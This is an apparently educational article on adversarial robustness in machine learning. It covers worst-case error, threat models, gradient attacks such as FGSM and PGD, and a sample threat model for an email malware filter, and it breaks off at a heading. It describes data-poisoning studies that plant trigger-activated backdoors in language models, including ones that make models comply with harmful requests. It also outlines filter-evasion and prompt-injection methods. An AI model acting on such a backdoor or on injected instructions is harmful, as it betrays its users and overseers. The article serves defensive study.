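# Adversarial robustness: protecting machine learning systems against deliberate attack

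## How a deliberate attack differs from an accidental failure

Research on adversarial robustness starts from the observation that a machine learning model which rarely fails by chance can fail almost every time for someone who looks for its errors. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly while someone is trying to make it fail. Spammers trying to evade filters were among the first attackers, and *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) dates the academic field to 2004. The field grew large about a decade later, after Christian Szegedy and co-authors showed that changing pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel pictures it had previously labelled correctly. Researchers have since fooled malware detectors, face recognition, voice assistants and language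 models. They disagree about what a defender should prepare for. Some study small, bounded changes to inputs, some study how attackers really operate, and some study the system around the model.

A model is a function that turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called parameters, until its outputs match the known answers on a large set of examples. The input is also a list of numbers. For example, a small colour picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of test images, contains 3,072 numbers. An error is an output that differs from the right answer, such as "harmless" for a malicious program. A language model's task seldom has one right answer, so its errors are outputs that the developer or the user had good reason to rule out.

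Ian Goodfellow and co-authors, writing on OpenAI's blog in 2017, defined an adversarial example as an input that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Many papers use the term more narrowly, to mean a slightly altered version of an input that the model had handled correctly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues keep the broad definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) because they think what matters is who supplied the input. Under this definition, a spammer who draws an advertisement from scratch to get it past a filter has made an adversarial example, even though it isn't an altered version of another picture.

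### Average error and worst-case error

Developers usually test a model on examples that they held back from training and count the mistakes. Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, y for the right answer, and L for the loss, a number that measures how bad the output is. The ordinary test estimates an average over inputs as they normally arrive:

average loss = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

An attacker does not draw inputs from that stream. He picks one from the set A of everything he is able to submit, and he picks the one that suits him. The quantity that matters to the defender is then the largest loss anywhere in the set:

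worst-case loss = max L(f(x′), y), over every x′ in A

A single bad input in A is enough to determine the second number, however rare that input is in normal use. The two numbers can differ greatly. Gilmer and colleagues report that, on one artificial dataset, an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs.

Much of the research literature measures a mixture of average-case and worst-case error. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write this as E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], which takes the highest loss L at any x′ within a fixed distance of each ordinary input x, then averages over x. This measures how many ordinary inputs have an error close by, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker who can choose the starting input.

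Average error is also far easier to measure than worst-case error. A few hundred or a few thousand samples give a fair estimate of the average, but random sampling is a poor way to find the worst case. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing any failure. The tester therefore has to search for errors, and finding none proves little. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the result of even a strong attack as an upper bound on true robustness, because the attack may have missed some errors. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that a score against a particular attack is useful only to the extent that the attack would have found any errors that exist.

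### A linear example

The difference between an accidental failure and a deliberate attack appears even in a very simple model. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the products to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. Each input lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that a picture scores 0.5, so the classifier answers "yes".

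A change of 0.01 in every input is between two and three steps on the usual scale of 255 brightness steps, and few people would see it. Each input's change moves the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, up or down. If the directions are random, most of the movements cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.01, to around 0.49 or 0.51. To flip the answer, the noise would have to land fifty standard deviations from its mean, which for practical purposes never happens.

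An attacker who knows the weights lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative one, so all 10,000 changes lower the score. Together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0. The picture now scores −0.5 and the answer is "no", although no input has moved further than it did under the random noise.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form. If a model has n inputs with an average weight of size m, and each input changes by ε, aligned changes shift the score by εmn. Random changes add up more slowly because, when the changes are independent, their mean squares add. In the example, each movement has a mean square of 0.0001², so the mean squares of ten thousand movements sum to 0.0001, and the typical shift is the square root of that, 0.01. With weights of equal size, the random shift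 is therefore εm√n, so aligned changes shift the score √n times as far. That ratio is 10 for a hundred inputs, 100 for ten thousand and 1,000 for a million.

The full factor of √n applies only when the weight is spread across the inputs. If one input carried nearly all of it, the attacker would gain little by coordinating changes across inputs, and random noise would be almost as effective. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) proves the square-root relation for linear classifiers under a similar condition, that the weights are random. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the relation to non-linear models whose decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes, curves only slightly.

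It is less certain that real neural networks are vulnerable for this reason. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are, because networks behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that networks were markedly more non-linear along the direction of an attack than along a random direction, the opposite of what the assumption predicts. Many small changes can still add up to a large effect, but the finding contradicts the claim, at least in its original form, that local linearity is the cause.

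Whether or not this explanation is correct, training on random noise did almost nothing to protect networks against deliberate attack in an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. They trained networks to read handwritten digits, then attacked them with changes lined up in the way just described, using the network's gradient in place of the weights. An ordinary network got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong. Networks trained on random noise of the same size per pixel got 86.2% or 90.4% wrong, depending on the kind of noise. A network trained on the attack itself got 17.9% wrong.

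### Repetition, and the test set attack

An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need to know the model's weights. An error rate of 0.1% is respectable for inputs that arrive by chance, but someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting at least one error. With 3,000 attempts, the probability rises to about 95%. To limit it to 1% over 1,000 attempts, the defender would need an error rate of about one in 100,000.

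Real tries are rarely independent. A fixed model gives the same answer to the same input, so the attacker has to vary the input, and near-copies of a failed attempt will mostly fail too. An attacker who learns from each reply succeeds more often than the formula predicts, but far less often if the operator closes the account after the first bad upload. The 63% figure is a useful reference point for thinking about persistence, but it is a forecast only when the tries are independent.

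Gilmer and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to research papers on defences, in a check they call the test set attack. The attacker submits unaltered inputs, of the kind the developers used to measure their error rate, until the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed is open to this attack, because all had some reported error on ordinary inputs. Many of the defences also raised that error in making the model more resistant to small alterations, which made it an easier target for this attack than a model with no defence. If a defence raises ordinary error from 5% to 10%, the expected number of tries falls from 20 to 10.

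People run this attack for fun. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone application that reports whether a photograph contains a hot dog, posted pictures that had fooled it, including a granola bar and a traffic cone. They presumably had no training in machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues tried an attack that took only slightly more effort. They drew a straight line at a random angle across images of handwritten digits, and what was then the best-defended model for such images made an error after a median of six tries.

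Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, disagreed with part of it in a subsection he wrote himself. He argued that the share of inputs that fail is mostly irrelevant to security, and that what matters is whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them, and use them against many models. His own gradient method produces essentially one altered image for each original. These images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, but an undefended model misclassifies nearly all of them. The number of tries an attacker needs also supports his argument. At a 0.1% error rate, an unskilled attacker needs 1,000 tries on average, while an attacker with a reliable method needs about one.

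Goodfellow proposed weighing ordinary errors against errors under attack according to how often the developer expects an attacker. In the case he reproduced, one defended model was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if the specified kind of attacker supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

### What an attacker can do that chance cannot

Accidental failures tend to be scattered. If two sensors each fail once in a thousand uses, independently of one another, they fail together once in a million, and much of safety engineering relies on calculations like this. The calculation no longer applies if an attacker can trigger both failures at once. An attacker can also choose when to strike, such as when no guard is watching the camera, and can reuse the same error until someone repairs it.

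An attacker can also reuse an adversarial example against other systems. Szegedy and co-authors noticed that a single example often fools models with different designs and training data. Goodfellow and colleagues later measured this between their hardened and ordinary digit readers. Images made to fool the hardened network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, and the rate in the other direction was 19.6%.

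Attackers also adapt to the defence. Spammers change their messages to get past a new filter, whereas fog does not change because a car company has trained its cars on it. Gilmer and colleagues recall a filter whose designers built it to withstand deliberate misspellings of typical spam words, a real and common trick at the time. The work was sensible, but years later there was still no perfect spam filter. They trace the difficulty to the order of moves. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, his inputs form a fixed population that the defender can sample and train on. There is no fixed population to learn from when the defender moves first and the attacker fits his inputs to the finished model.

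The harm an error causes depends on what the system does next. A malware detector that flags a harmless program causes annoyance, while one that passes a malicious program lets it run, which is why Carlini and colleagues note that a defender may care about only one direction of error. For email, the false alarm is the worse error, because losing an important message does more harm than letting an advertisement through. A car that fails to detect a person may hit them, but one that misreads a stop sign may do no harm if its designers allowed for missing signs, which they have to do anyway because signs blow over. If a language model that reads a user's mail follows instructions in a hostile message, it produces an odd paragraph when it can write only to its user, but leaks private data when it can also send messages.

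### Are attacks and rare accidents one problem?

Despite these differences, both kinds of failure involve inputs that ordinary testing misses. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, list the two side by side. Their examples of rare accidents include a stop sign printed on a shirt, a stop sign that a traffic officer holds upside down, and the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and erased a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. They briefly suggest that the two research areas might be unified, because a system built to withstand the worst attacks may also withstand rare accidents. There is good evidence that combining the two helps find failures, but the evidence that it helps prevent them is mixed.

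Searching for accidents as an adversary would is worthwhile even where no adversary exists. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers may want to test against the worst possible situation even if they don't believe anyone would try to make it crash. Random testing is too slow for this. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) points out that showing a failure rate to be below ε takes at least 1/ε trials, so a limit of one crash in 100 million miles requires at least 100 million miles of driving. Even that would be weak evidence, because a car that crashes at exactly the limit would have a 37% chance of driving the whole distance without a crash, by the same arithmetic that gave the persistent attacker his 63%.

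Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, searched for crashes deliberately instead. They trained a failure predictor on records from earlier, less reliable versions of the software, drew batches of ordinary starting situations, and ran only the situation in each batch that the predictor rated most dangerous. For a simulated car, random testing needed a median of 1,000 runs to find a crash and the directed search needed 5. For a simulated human body that had to stay on its feet, the figures were 110,000 and 33. Across the agents tested, the directed search needed a median of 198 times fewer runs for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the body. They could also estimate how often the failures would occur by chance by correcting for the biased choice of situations. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, likewise estimate what share of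 inputs violates a stated requirement, whereas formal verification shows only whether any input does.

Uesato and colleagues' search works for accidental failures because every situation it tries is one the system could ordinarily encounter. However, its predictor relies on earlier versions of the system failing in ways related to the final version's failures, so it could miss a wholly new kind of failure.

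The best argument for treating accidental failures and deliberate attacks as one problem when trying to prevent them comes from Ford and colleagues. For a linear model on CIFAR-10 pictures, they used the error rate under random noise to calculate the distance from the original picture to the nearest error. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of the 3,072 values puts a typical noisy picture at a distance of 5.54 from the original. If the model errs on 1% of such pictures, it must also have an error at a distance of 0.23, more than twenty times closer. In several real networks, the nearest errors they could find were at roughly the distance this calculation predicts. In their account, accidental and adversarial errors belong to the same region of misclassified pictures, and the attacker finds the point in that region closest to the original.

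Training on noise gave Ford and colleagues' networks some resistance to attack, which seems to contradict Goodfellow's digit experiment. The difference is probably due to the size of the noise. Goodfellow and colleagues used noise no larger per pixel than the attack, whereas Ford and colleagues used noise with a total length of up to about 22 on CIFAR-10, against attacks of length 1 or less.

Robustness to attack does not carry over to every kind of accident. The adversarially trained network of Ford and colleagues improved on noise and blur but got worse on fog and changes of contrast. At the most severe contrast setting it scored 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. A guarantee over the attacker's set A covers an accident only if the accident lies in A, and heavy fog falls far outside a set of tiny pixel changes. Adversarial errors can also differ from ordinary ones. Kindermans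 and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found that ordinary errors on an artificial visual task lay close to the true boundary between classes, where people also struggle, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often blatant. When they restricted the attacker to images that the task could produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones weakly at best, and that only more diverse training data helped against several natural changes.

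Hardening a model against attack can make some accidental failures more likely. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary classifiers did. Such a model identifies a waterbird partly by the water, and fails when the bird stands on land. The researchers explain this using a linear model. If the total change an attacker can make is limited, a model that uses additional clues, even poor ones, forces the attacker to spread that change more thinly, so adversarial training makes the model more likely to use the background. If the limit applies to each input value separately, the attacker can alter every clue without altering any of them less, and training no longer has this effect unless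 the poor clues vary on a larger scale than the good ones.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, narrow the result further. They find that when the change to each value is limited separately, training on attacked data can reduce reliance on misleading clues, provided those clues match the right answer only moderately often or the genuine clue is easy to learn. Their evidence is a proof for linear classifiers and experiments on synthetic data, so how often photographs meet either condition remains unknown.

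## Describing the attacker: goals, knowledge, access and permitted changes

The worst-case loss is the maximum loss over A, the set of inputs an attacker can submit, so calculating it requires specifying A. If A contains every possible input, no imperfect classifier is robust, because A includes the ordinary inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. If A contains only the original input, every correct answer is robust. A developer who calls a model "robust" without describing the attacker could mean anything between these extremes.

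A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can change. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because nobody can test the defender's claim without it. If a critic fools a model that has no stated threat model, the developer can always reply that he never meant that kind of attack to count. Critics have to keep to the threat model too. If a developer claims that a model withstands any change with an l_2 norm (the straight-line distance between two inputs) of up to 1.5, an attack that uses a different measure of change may expose a serious weakness, but it doesn't refute the claim.

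The description also has to limit what the attacker can do. An attacker who can do anything could overwrite the model's parameters, and no improvement to the model would prevent that. Gilmer and colleagues ask for limits that still allow the attacker to do damage, so that neither side is certain to win.

The usual headings are about twenty years old. Marco Barreno and co-authors, writing from 2006 onward, sorted attacks by whether they interfere with training, what kind of harm they do, and whether they aim at particular inputs. Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli later reviewed the field and, according to Gilmer and colleagues, found that most research on small perturbations had developed with little connection to this earlier work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since tried to standardise the vocabulary. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, circulated a draft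 taxonomy, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) published a later version as *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The current edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

### Goals

An attack is targeted if the attacker needs one particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. Someone who wants to enter a building as its director must make the face recognition system identify him as the director. Someone banned from the building only needs the system not to recognise him. A targeted attack is at least as hard as an untargeted one, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success.

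In an evasion attack, the attacker designs an input that a trained model will get wrong, as a spammer does. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the examples from which the model learns. In model extraction, the attacker submits inputs and uses the answers to build a copy of the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that nobody can recover an exact copy this way, but one that does the same job about as well is often enough. Attackers often use extraction to prepare for evasion, because they can study the copy in detail.

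The same method can serve different goals. Poisoning can make a model wrong about a few inputs the attacker cares about, which Vassilev and colleagues call an integrity violation, or make it useless to everyone, which they call an availability breakdown. In 2008, Nelson and co-authors designed an availability attack on a spam filter. They wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it would start blocking legitimate messages. Vassilev and colleagues class extraction as a privacy compromise. For systems that generate text or images, they add misuse, in which the attacker is a user who wants output that the developer has tried to prevent, as in a jailbreak.

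### Knowledge and access

With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute the gradient, which he uses to find how to change each part of the input to increase the loss fastest. With black-box access, he can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, so how much he learns depends on what the model returns. If a malware filter reports a score and a small edit lowers it from 0.93 to 0.91, the attacker knows the edit helped, and with enough queries he can estimate the gradient. If the filter reports only a label, he may get "malicious" both before and after the edit, and he has to search for the point at which the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues call intermediate cases grey-box, such as when the attacker knows the model's architecture (how its computations are arranged) but not its parameters.

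An attacker who can't query the target model can train a substitute, craft an input that fools it, and hope the target makes the same error. The attacker must guess the target's training data, its architecture, and the proportion of each class in the data. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) point out in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* that each guess may be right or wrong, which makes eight cases, and that the attacker usually can't tell which case applies. They collected images for three two-class tasks, such as cats against dogs, once through Google and once through Bing, and ran about 13,000 tests with three architectures and four class balances. Wrong guesses about the data, architecture or class balance each noticeably lowered the attacker's success rate. Many earlier experiments with such transfer attacks gave attacker and defender the same dataset, class balance and architecture, which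 is the easiest of the eight cases for the attacker.

Language models can give attackers other forms of access. Some services let customers train the model further, and some developers publish the model's parameters. An attacker may also control a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else, which allows prompt injection.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers follow a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883: a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design except a small secret, such as a key. Defenders are often tempted to assume instead that the attacker won't know how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning, accepting a secret only if the defender can replace it easily after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system.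 Random noise drawn afresh for each input qualifies, because knowing how the system draws it doesn't reveal the next draw. A fixed list of numbers added to the output scores fails, because an attacker who knows the original scores can subtract them and recover the list.

A model's parameters are a poor secret to rely on, because training a replacement may be expensive and extraction attacks recover some of the information through ordinary queries. This is one reason to test a defence against an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Another is that the result also covers less informed attackers, since an attacker with full knowledge can do anything they can.

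A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. If a model appears more robust to white-box attacks than to black-box ones, the white-box test must therefore have missed successful attacks, perhaps because the search got stuck. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion and found worrying examples in published papers. The same check applies to goals, because a model can't be safer against an attacker who accepts any error than against one who needs a particular error.

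A developer who assumes a strong attacker may reject a defence that would have stopped the people who actually attack the system. Vassilev and colleagues describe full knowledge as a very strong assumption and regard black-box attacks as the most practical. Carlini and colleagues also accept that a test of a spam detector against outsiders should differ from a worst-case test of a car's vision system, but even for the spam detector they would assume that the outsiders know the defence algorithm.

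### Control over training data alone

Some attackers never interact with the finished model but can add to its training data. Developers of large language models collect much of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Datasets are often lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the content there.

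An attacker who controls some of the training data may want to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it because the model otherwise behaves normally. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text.

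Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. They designed these documents to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

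The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest when trained on its standard amount of text. Success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller percentage.

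Two further experiments gave similar results. In the first, the researchers resumed training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. In the second, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. For the Llama model, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

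Given these results, a fixed percentage is a poor way to describe this attacker, at least for models up to 13 billion parameters. The results don't show that 250 web pages can make a commercial assistant dangerous. The experiments that poisoned web-style text produced only simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language. The harmful behaviour came from poisoned fine-tuning data, which an outsider may find much harder to reach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the early stage survives realistic safety training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. More complicated behaviours, such as an agent that acts maliciously only in certain situations, may also need more examples.

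### Permitted changes

Gilmer and colleagues divide the attacker's options against a trained model into five classes, based on whether the attacker chooses the starting point and what must still be true of the input after the attacker changes it.

In the strictest class, the indistinguishable perturbation, the attacker receives an ordinary input and may change it only in ways that a person can't detect by comparing the original with the changed version. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers face this limit and found none. Attackers often benefit from being less noticeable, for example because they can deny what they did or continue for longer, but they can try a visible change if an invisible one doesn't work.

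A content-preserving perturbation also starts from an input the attacker didn't choose, but he may change it as visibly as he likes as long as the content survives. For example, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture, add a large border, or film a television screen to get past automatic copyright detection. Viewers can see the changes, but they are on the attacker's side because they only want to watch the fight. Pirates have also hidden films inside 360-degree videos to fool YouTube's system.

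Gilmer and colleagues call an input non-suspicious if it only has to look or sound genuine to a person. Their example is a voice assistant such as the Amazon Echo, which an attacker might try to control through a voicemail or television advertisement that seems innocent to the people in the room. They admit that the example assumes someone is listening and the device does not confirm the order aloud, since its reply would reveal the attack. It is also unclear what sounds suspicious. Researchers have fooled speech recognition with recordings 99% similar to the original and with noises that no listener could understand. In some homes, a short burst of noise might attract no more attention than an altered recording.

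A content-constrained input can be anything that carries the content the attacker needs to deliver. A spam email, for example, must contain the advertisement but need not resemble any earlier message. Malware also belongs in this category, although it must preserve the program's function and no person need ever look at it. The last category is unconstrained inputs, where the attacker can submit anything that works. A thief trying to unlock a stolen iPhone X can use any false face the phone accepts, because no person has to be deceived.

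The classes overlap, since any content-preserving change also satisfies a content constraint, and an unconstrained attacker can do everything the others can. Physical limits apply separately. The thief has to build the false face, and an attacker who alters a road sign needs the changes to survive rain and work from different viewing angles.

Much of the research uses a numerical limit instead of these human judgements. Under an l_∞ limit of ε, the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. An l_0 limit restricts how many values the attacker changes, but not by how much. Gilmer and colleagues consider indistinguishable perturbations the closest of their classes to these limits, but not a good match.

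### Order of play

A threat model also has to state who moves first, since an attacker who moves last can fit his inputs to the finished model. A reactive defender studies current attacks and adapts to them, while a proactive one has to anticipate attacks that nobody has made yet. Gilmer and colleagues take this distinction from Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Roli, and think that more attention to it would have prevented some wasted effort. Several papers proposed detectors that recognised adversarial examples by their statistical traces, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then bypassed ten detection methods. A detector that fails against attackers who design their inputs around it may still catch a known attack, but many papers didn't state whether they were claiming a reactive or a proactive defence.

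Most real attackers and defenders face each other repeatedly, as spammers and filter operators have for decades. A defender can therefore do well without being unbeatable if they fix errors faster than attackers can profit from them. However, retraining a filter on recent attacks also gives attackers a way to poison it, because they supply that training data. Vassilev and colleagues report that, around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail in an attempt to corrupt its spam classifier and get later malicious messages through.

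Poisoning partly reverses the order in which the attacker and defender act. Souly and colleagues observe that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before training, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

### A threat model for an email malware filter

Suppose a company scans email attachments with a learned classifier that it retrains every week. The attacker is a criminal group that wants one employee's computer to run ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment. The company might fill in its threat model as follows (the numbers are invented).

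| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Evasion. Success means that the filter passes one working malicious file; false alarms don't count. |
| Knowledge | The filter's design, the features it examines and the training method, but not its current parameters. |
| Access | Answers only: the group sees whether a message bounces. It can send 50 different files a week before the company blocks it. |
| Training data | The group can upload files to a public malware-sharing service that supplies the filter's training data, but it can't choose their labels. |
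| Permitted changes | Any file that opens on an employee's computer and still encrypts the disk. The covering message must not look suspicious. |
| Order of play | The company moves first each week. The group responds, and the contest repeats. |
| Claim | The group succeeds in at most 1% of weeks. |

The company can now test its claim. If the 50 attempts were independent, the filter could pass no more than about one malicious file in 5,000 to keep the group's overall chance of success to 1%. A real group would learn from each rejection, so the company needs a tester who does the same.

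The limit of 50 files is the weakest assumption because it holds only if the group can't test files elsewhere. A group that buys the same product can test as many files as it likes on its own copy. Without a copy, it could train a substitute model. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers used a substitute model to evade the email protection system of Proofpoint, a security company. A cautious company would therefore remove the limit and test the filter against an attacker who sends only files he already expects to pass.

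Attackers have also manipulated training data in at least one real case. According to Vassilev and colleagues, someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, which caused the VirusTotal threat intelligence service to misclassify that family. The uploader didn't need to control the labels, because anti-virus signatures or other outside methods often supply them.

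The group may alter any number of bytes in the program. Malware authors already encrypt the harmful part of a program and vary the code that decrypts it, so two copies can look very different but do the same damage. The covering message has a separate constraint, because an employee must be willing to open the attachment.

The table leaves out links to malicious websites, stolen passwords and telephone calls to the help desk. A group that finds the filter too difficult to get past can use any of these instead, so the company could lose its files even if the filter meets its 1% claim.

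## The case for studying small, bounded changes to inputs

The criminal group trying to get past the email filter can rewrite its program, its message and its whole plan. Much academic research studies a far more limited attacker, who starts with a picture that a model classifies correctly and can change each pixel's brightness by only a few steps. Researchers know this problem is artificial. Carlini and colleagues write that it "does not perfectly match real-world threats", but they defend it because its limits are exact enough to measure and because a model that fails here will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the main public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, describes robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

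A model's failure against small changes largely carries over to attackers who can make larger ones, because worst-case loss is a maximum over the set A of allowed inputs, and adding inputs to A can't lower that maximum. If changing a picture's pixels by at most eight brightness steps can cause an error, an attacker allowed eighty steps can cause it too. The argument may not hold for attackers whose set is different rather than larger. Someone who paints on a road sign can make big changes but can't set individual pixels in the car's camera, so he may be unable to cause an error that depends on exact pixel values.

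Small changes also help the tester, who needs to know the right answer for every altered input. A person has to look at a picture drawn from scratch to decide what it shows, but a very slightly altered picture can keep its old label. Croce and colleagues use limits that researchers chose so that the true class should stay the same, which lets a computer generate and score millions of attacks without anyone looking at them.

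Some researchers, with no attacker in mind, use robustness to small changes to measure how far a model's way of recognising things still differs from a person's. Carlini and colleagues point out that machines match or beat people on many standard tasks, yet an adversary can often reduce the same machines to random guessing. People do not fail like this, although they appear vulnerable to some adversarial examples when they have very little time to look.

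### Measuring the size of a change

A norm reduces a change, which is a list of numbers, to one number. For a change δ with entries δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the l_p norm is

‖δ‖_p = ( |δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … )^(1/p)

If an attacker changes a greyscale picture of four pixels by (3, −4, 0, 0) brightness steps, the l_1 norm of the change is the sum of the sizes, 3 + 4 = 7. The l_2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(9 + 16) = 5. As p grows, the largest entry counts for more in the l_p norm, and the l_∞ norm is the size of the largest entry, 4. Researchers also use l_0, the number of entries that changed, which is 2 here. It isn't strictly a norm, because doubling the change leaves it at 2.

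The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker may make. An l_∞ limit of 4 allows the change (4, 4, 4, 4), which has an l_2 norm of 8. An l_2 limit of 5 rules that change out but allows (5, 0, 0, 0), which exceeds the l_∞ limit of 4.

On RobustBench, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit ε for CIFAR-10 pictures is 8/255 under l_∞, or eight brightness steps per value, and 0.5 under l_2. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the l_∞ limit is 4/255. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an l_2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the l_2 limit. Under that l_2 limit, an attacker can change every value by about 2.3 steps, or a single value by 127 steps.

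### The one-step attack

Write g for the gradient that a white-box attacker can compute, with one number for each input value. For a small enough change δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

Under an l_∞ limit, each δᵢ can be anything between −ε and +ε, whatever the others are. The attacker can therefore maximise the terms one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, he raises the value by ε, and if gᵢ is negative, he lowers it by ε. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 and used in their attack on digit readers:

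x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

With a gradient of (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the attack adds (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the formula gives a predicted rise in loss of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. Every value moves by the full amount, even where the gradient is small, for the same reason that all 10,000 changes in the linear example worked in the same direction. Under an l_2 limit, the best step points along the gradient, so values with larger gradients change more. With the same gradient and ε, that step would raise the loss by about 0.23.

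FGSM takes little compute because it needs only one gradient computation. But it relies on an approximation. The gradient describes the loss at the original picture, and the loss may curve over a step of eight brightness levels. The attack can then step past an image that the model would have misclassified, or move in a direction that stops being useful halfway.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single long step with many short ones and looks at the gradient again after each. Despite its name, it climbs the loss here. It works as follows under an l_∞ limit:

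1. Start at a random point within ε of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has gone beyond ε back to the limit, and any value outside the valid brightness range back into it. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, or until the model makes an error.

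A pixel with a brightness of 100 and a limit of 8 on the change may end anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the attack starts it at 105, the step is 2 and the gradient is positive. The pixel moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. Other pixels have also moved, so the gradient for this one may now be negative. If it is, the next step moves the pixel back to 106, whereas FGSM would have left it at 108.

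PGD still increases the loss through local steps, so it can stop at a point that is worse for the model than its surroundings but not the worst in the permitted set. The attacker can restart from other random points and keep the best result. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Aleksander Mądry and co-authors ran PGD from many starts and found that the final losses were very similar. They took this as evidence that PGD finds nearly the worst point any gradient-based attack could find. Their evidence was experimental, and later attacks lowered the robust accuracy of many models a little further.

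### Adversarial training

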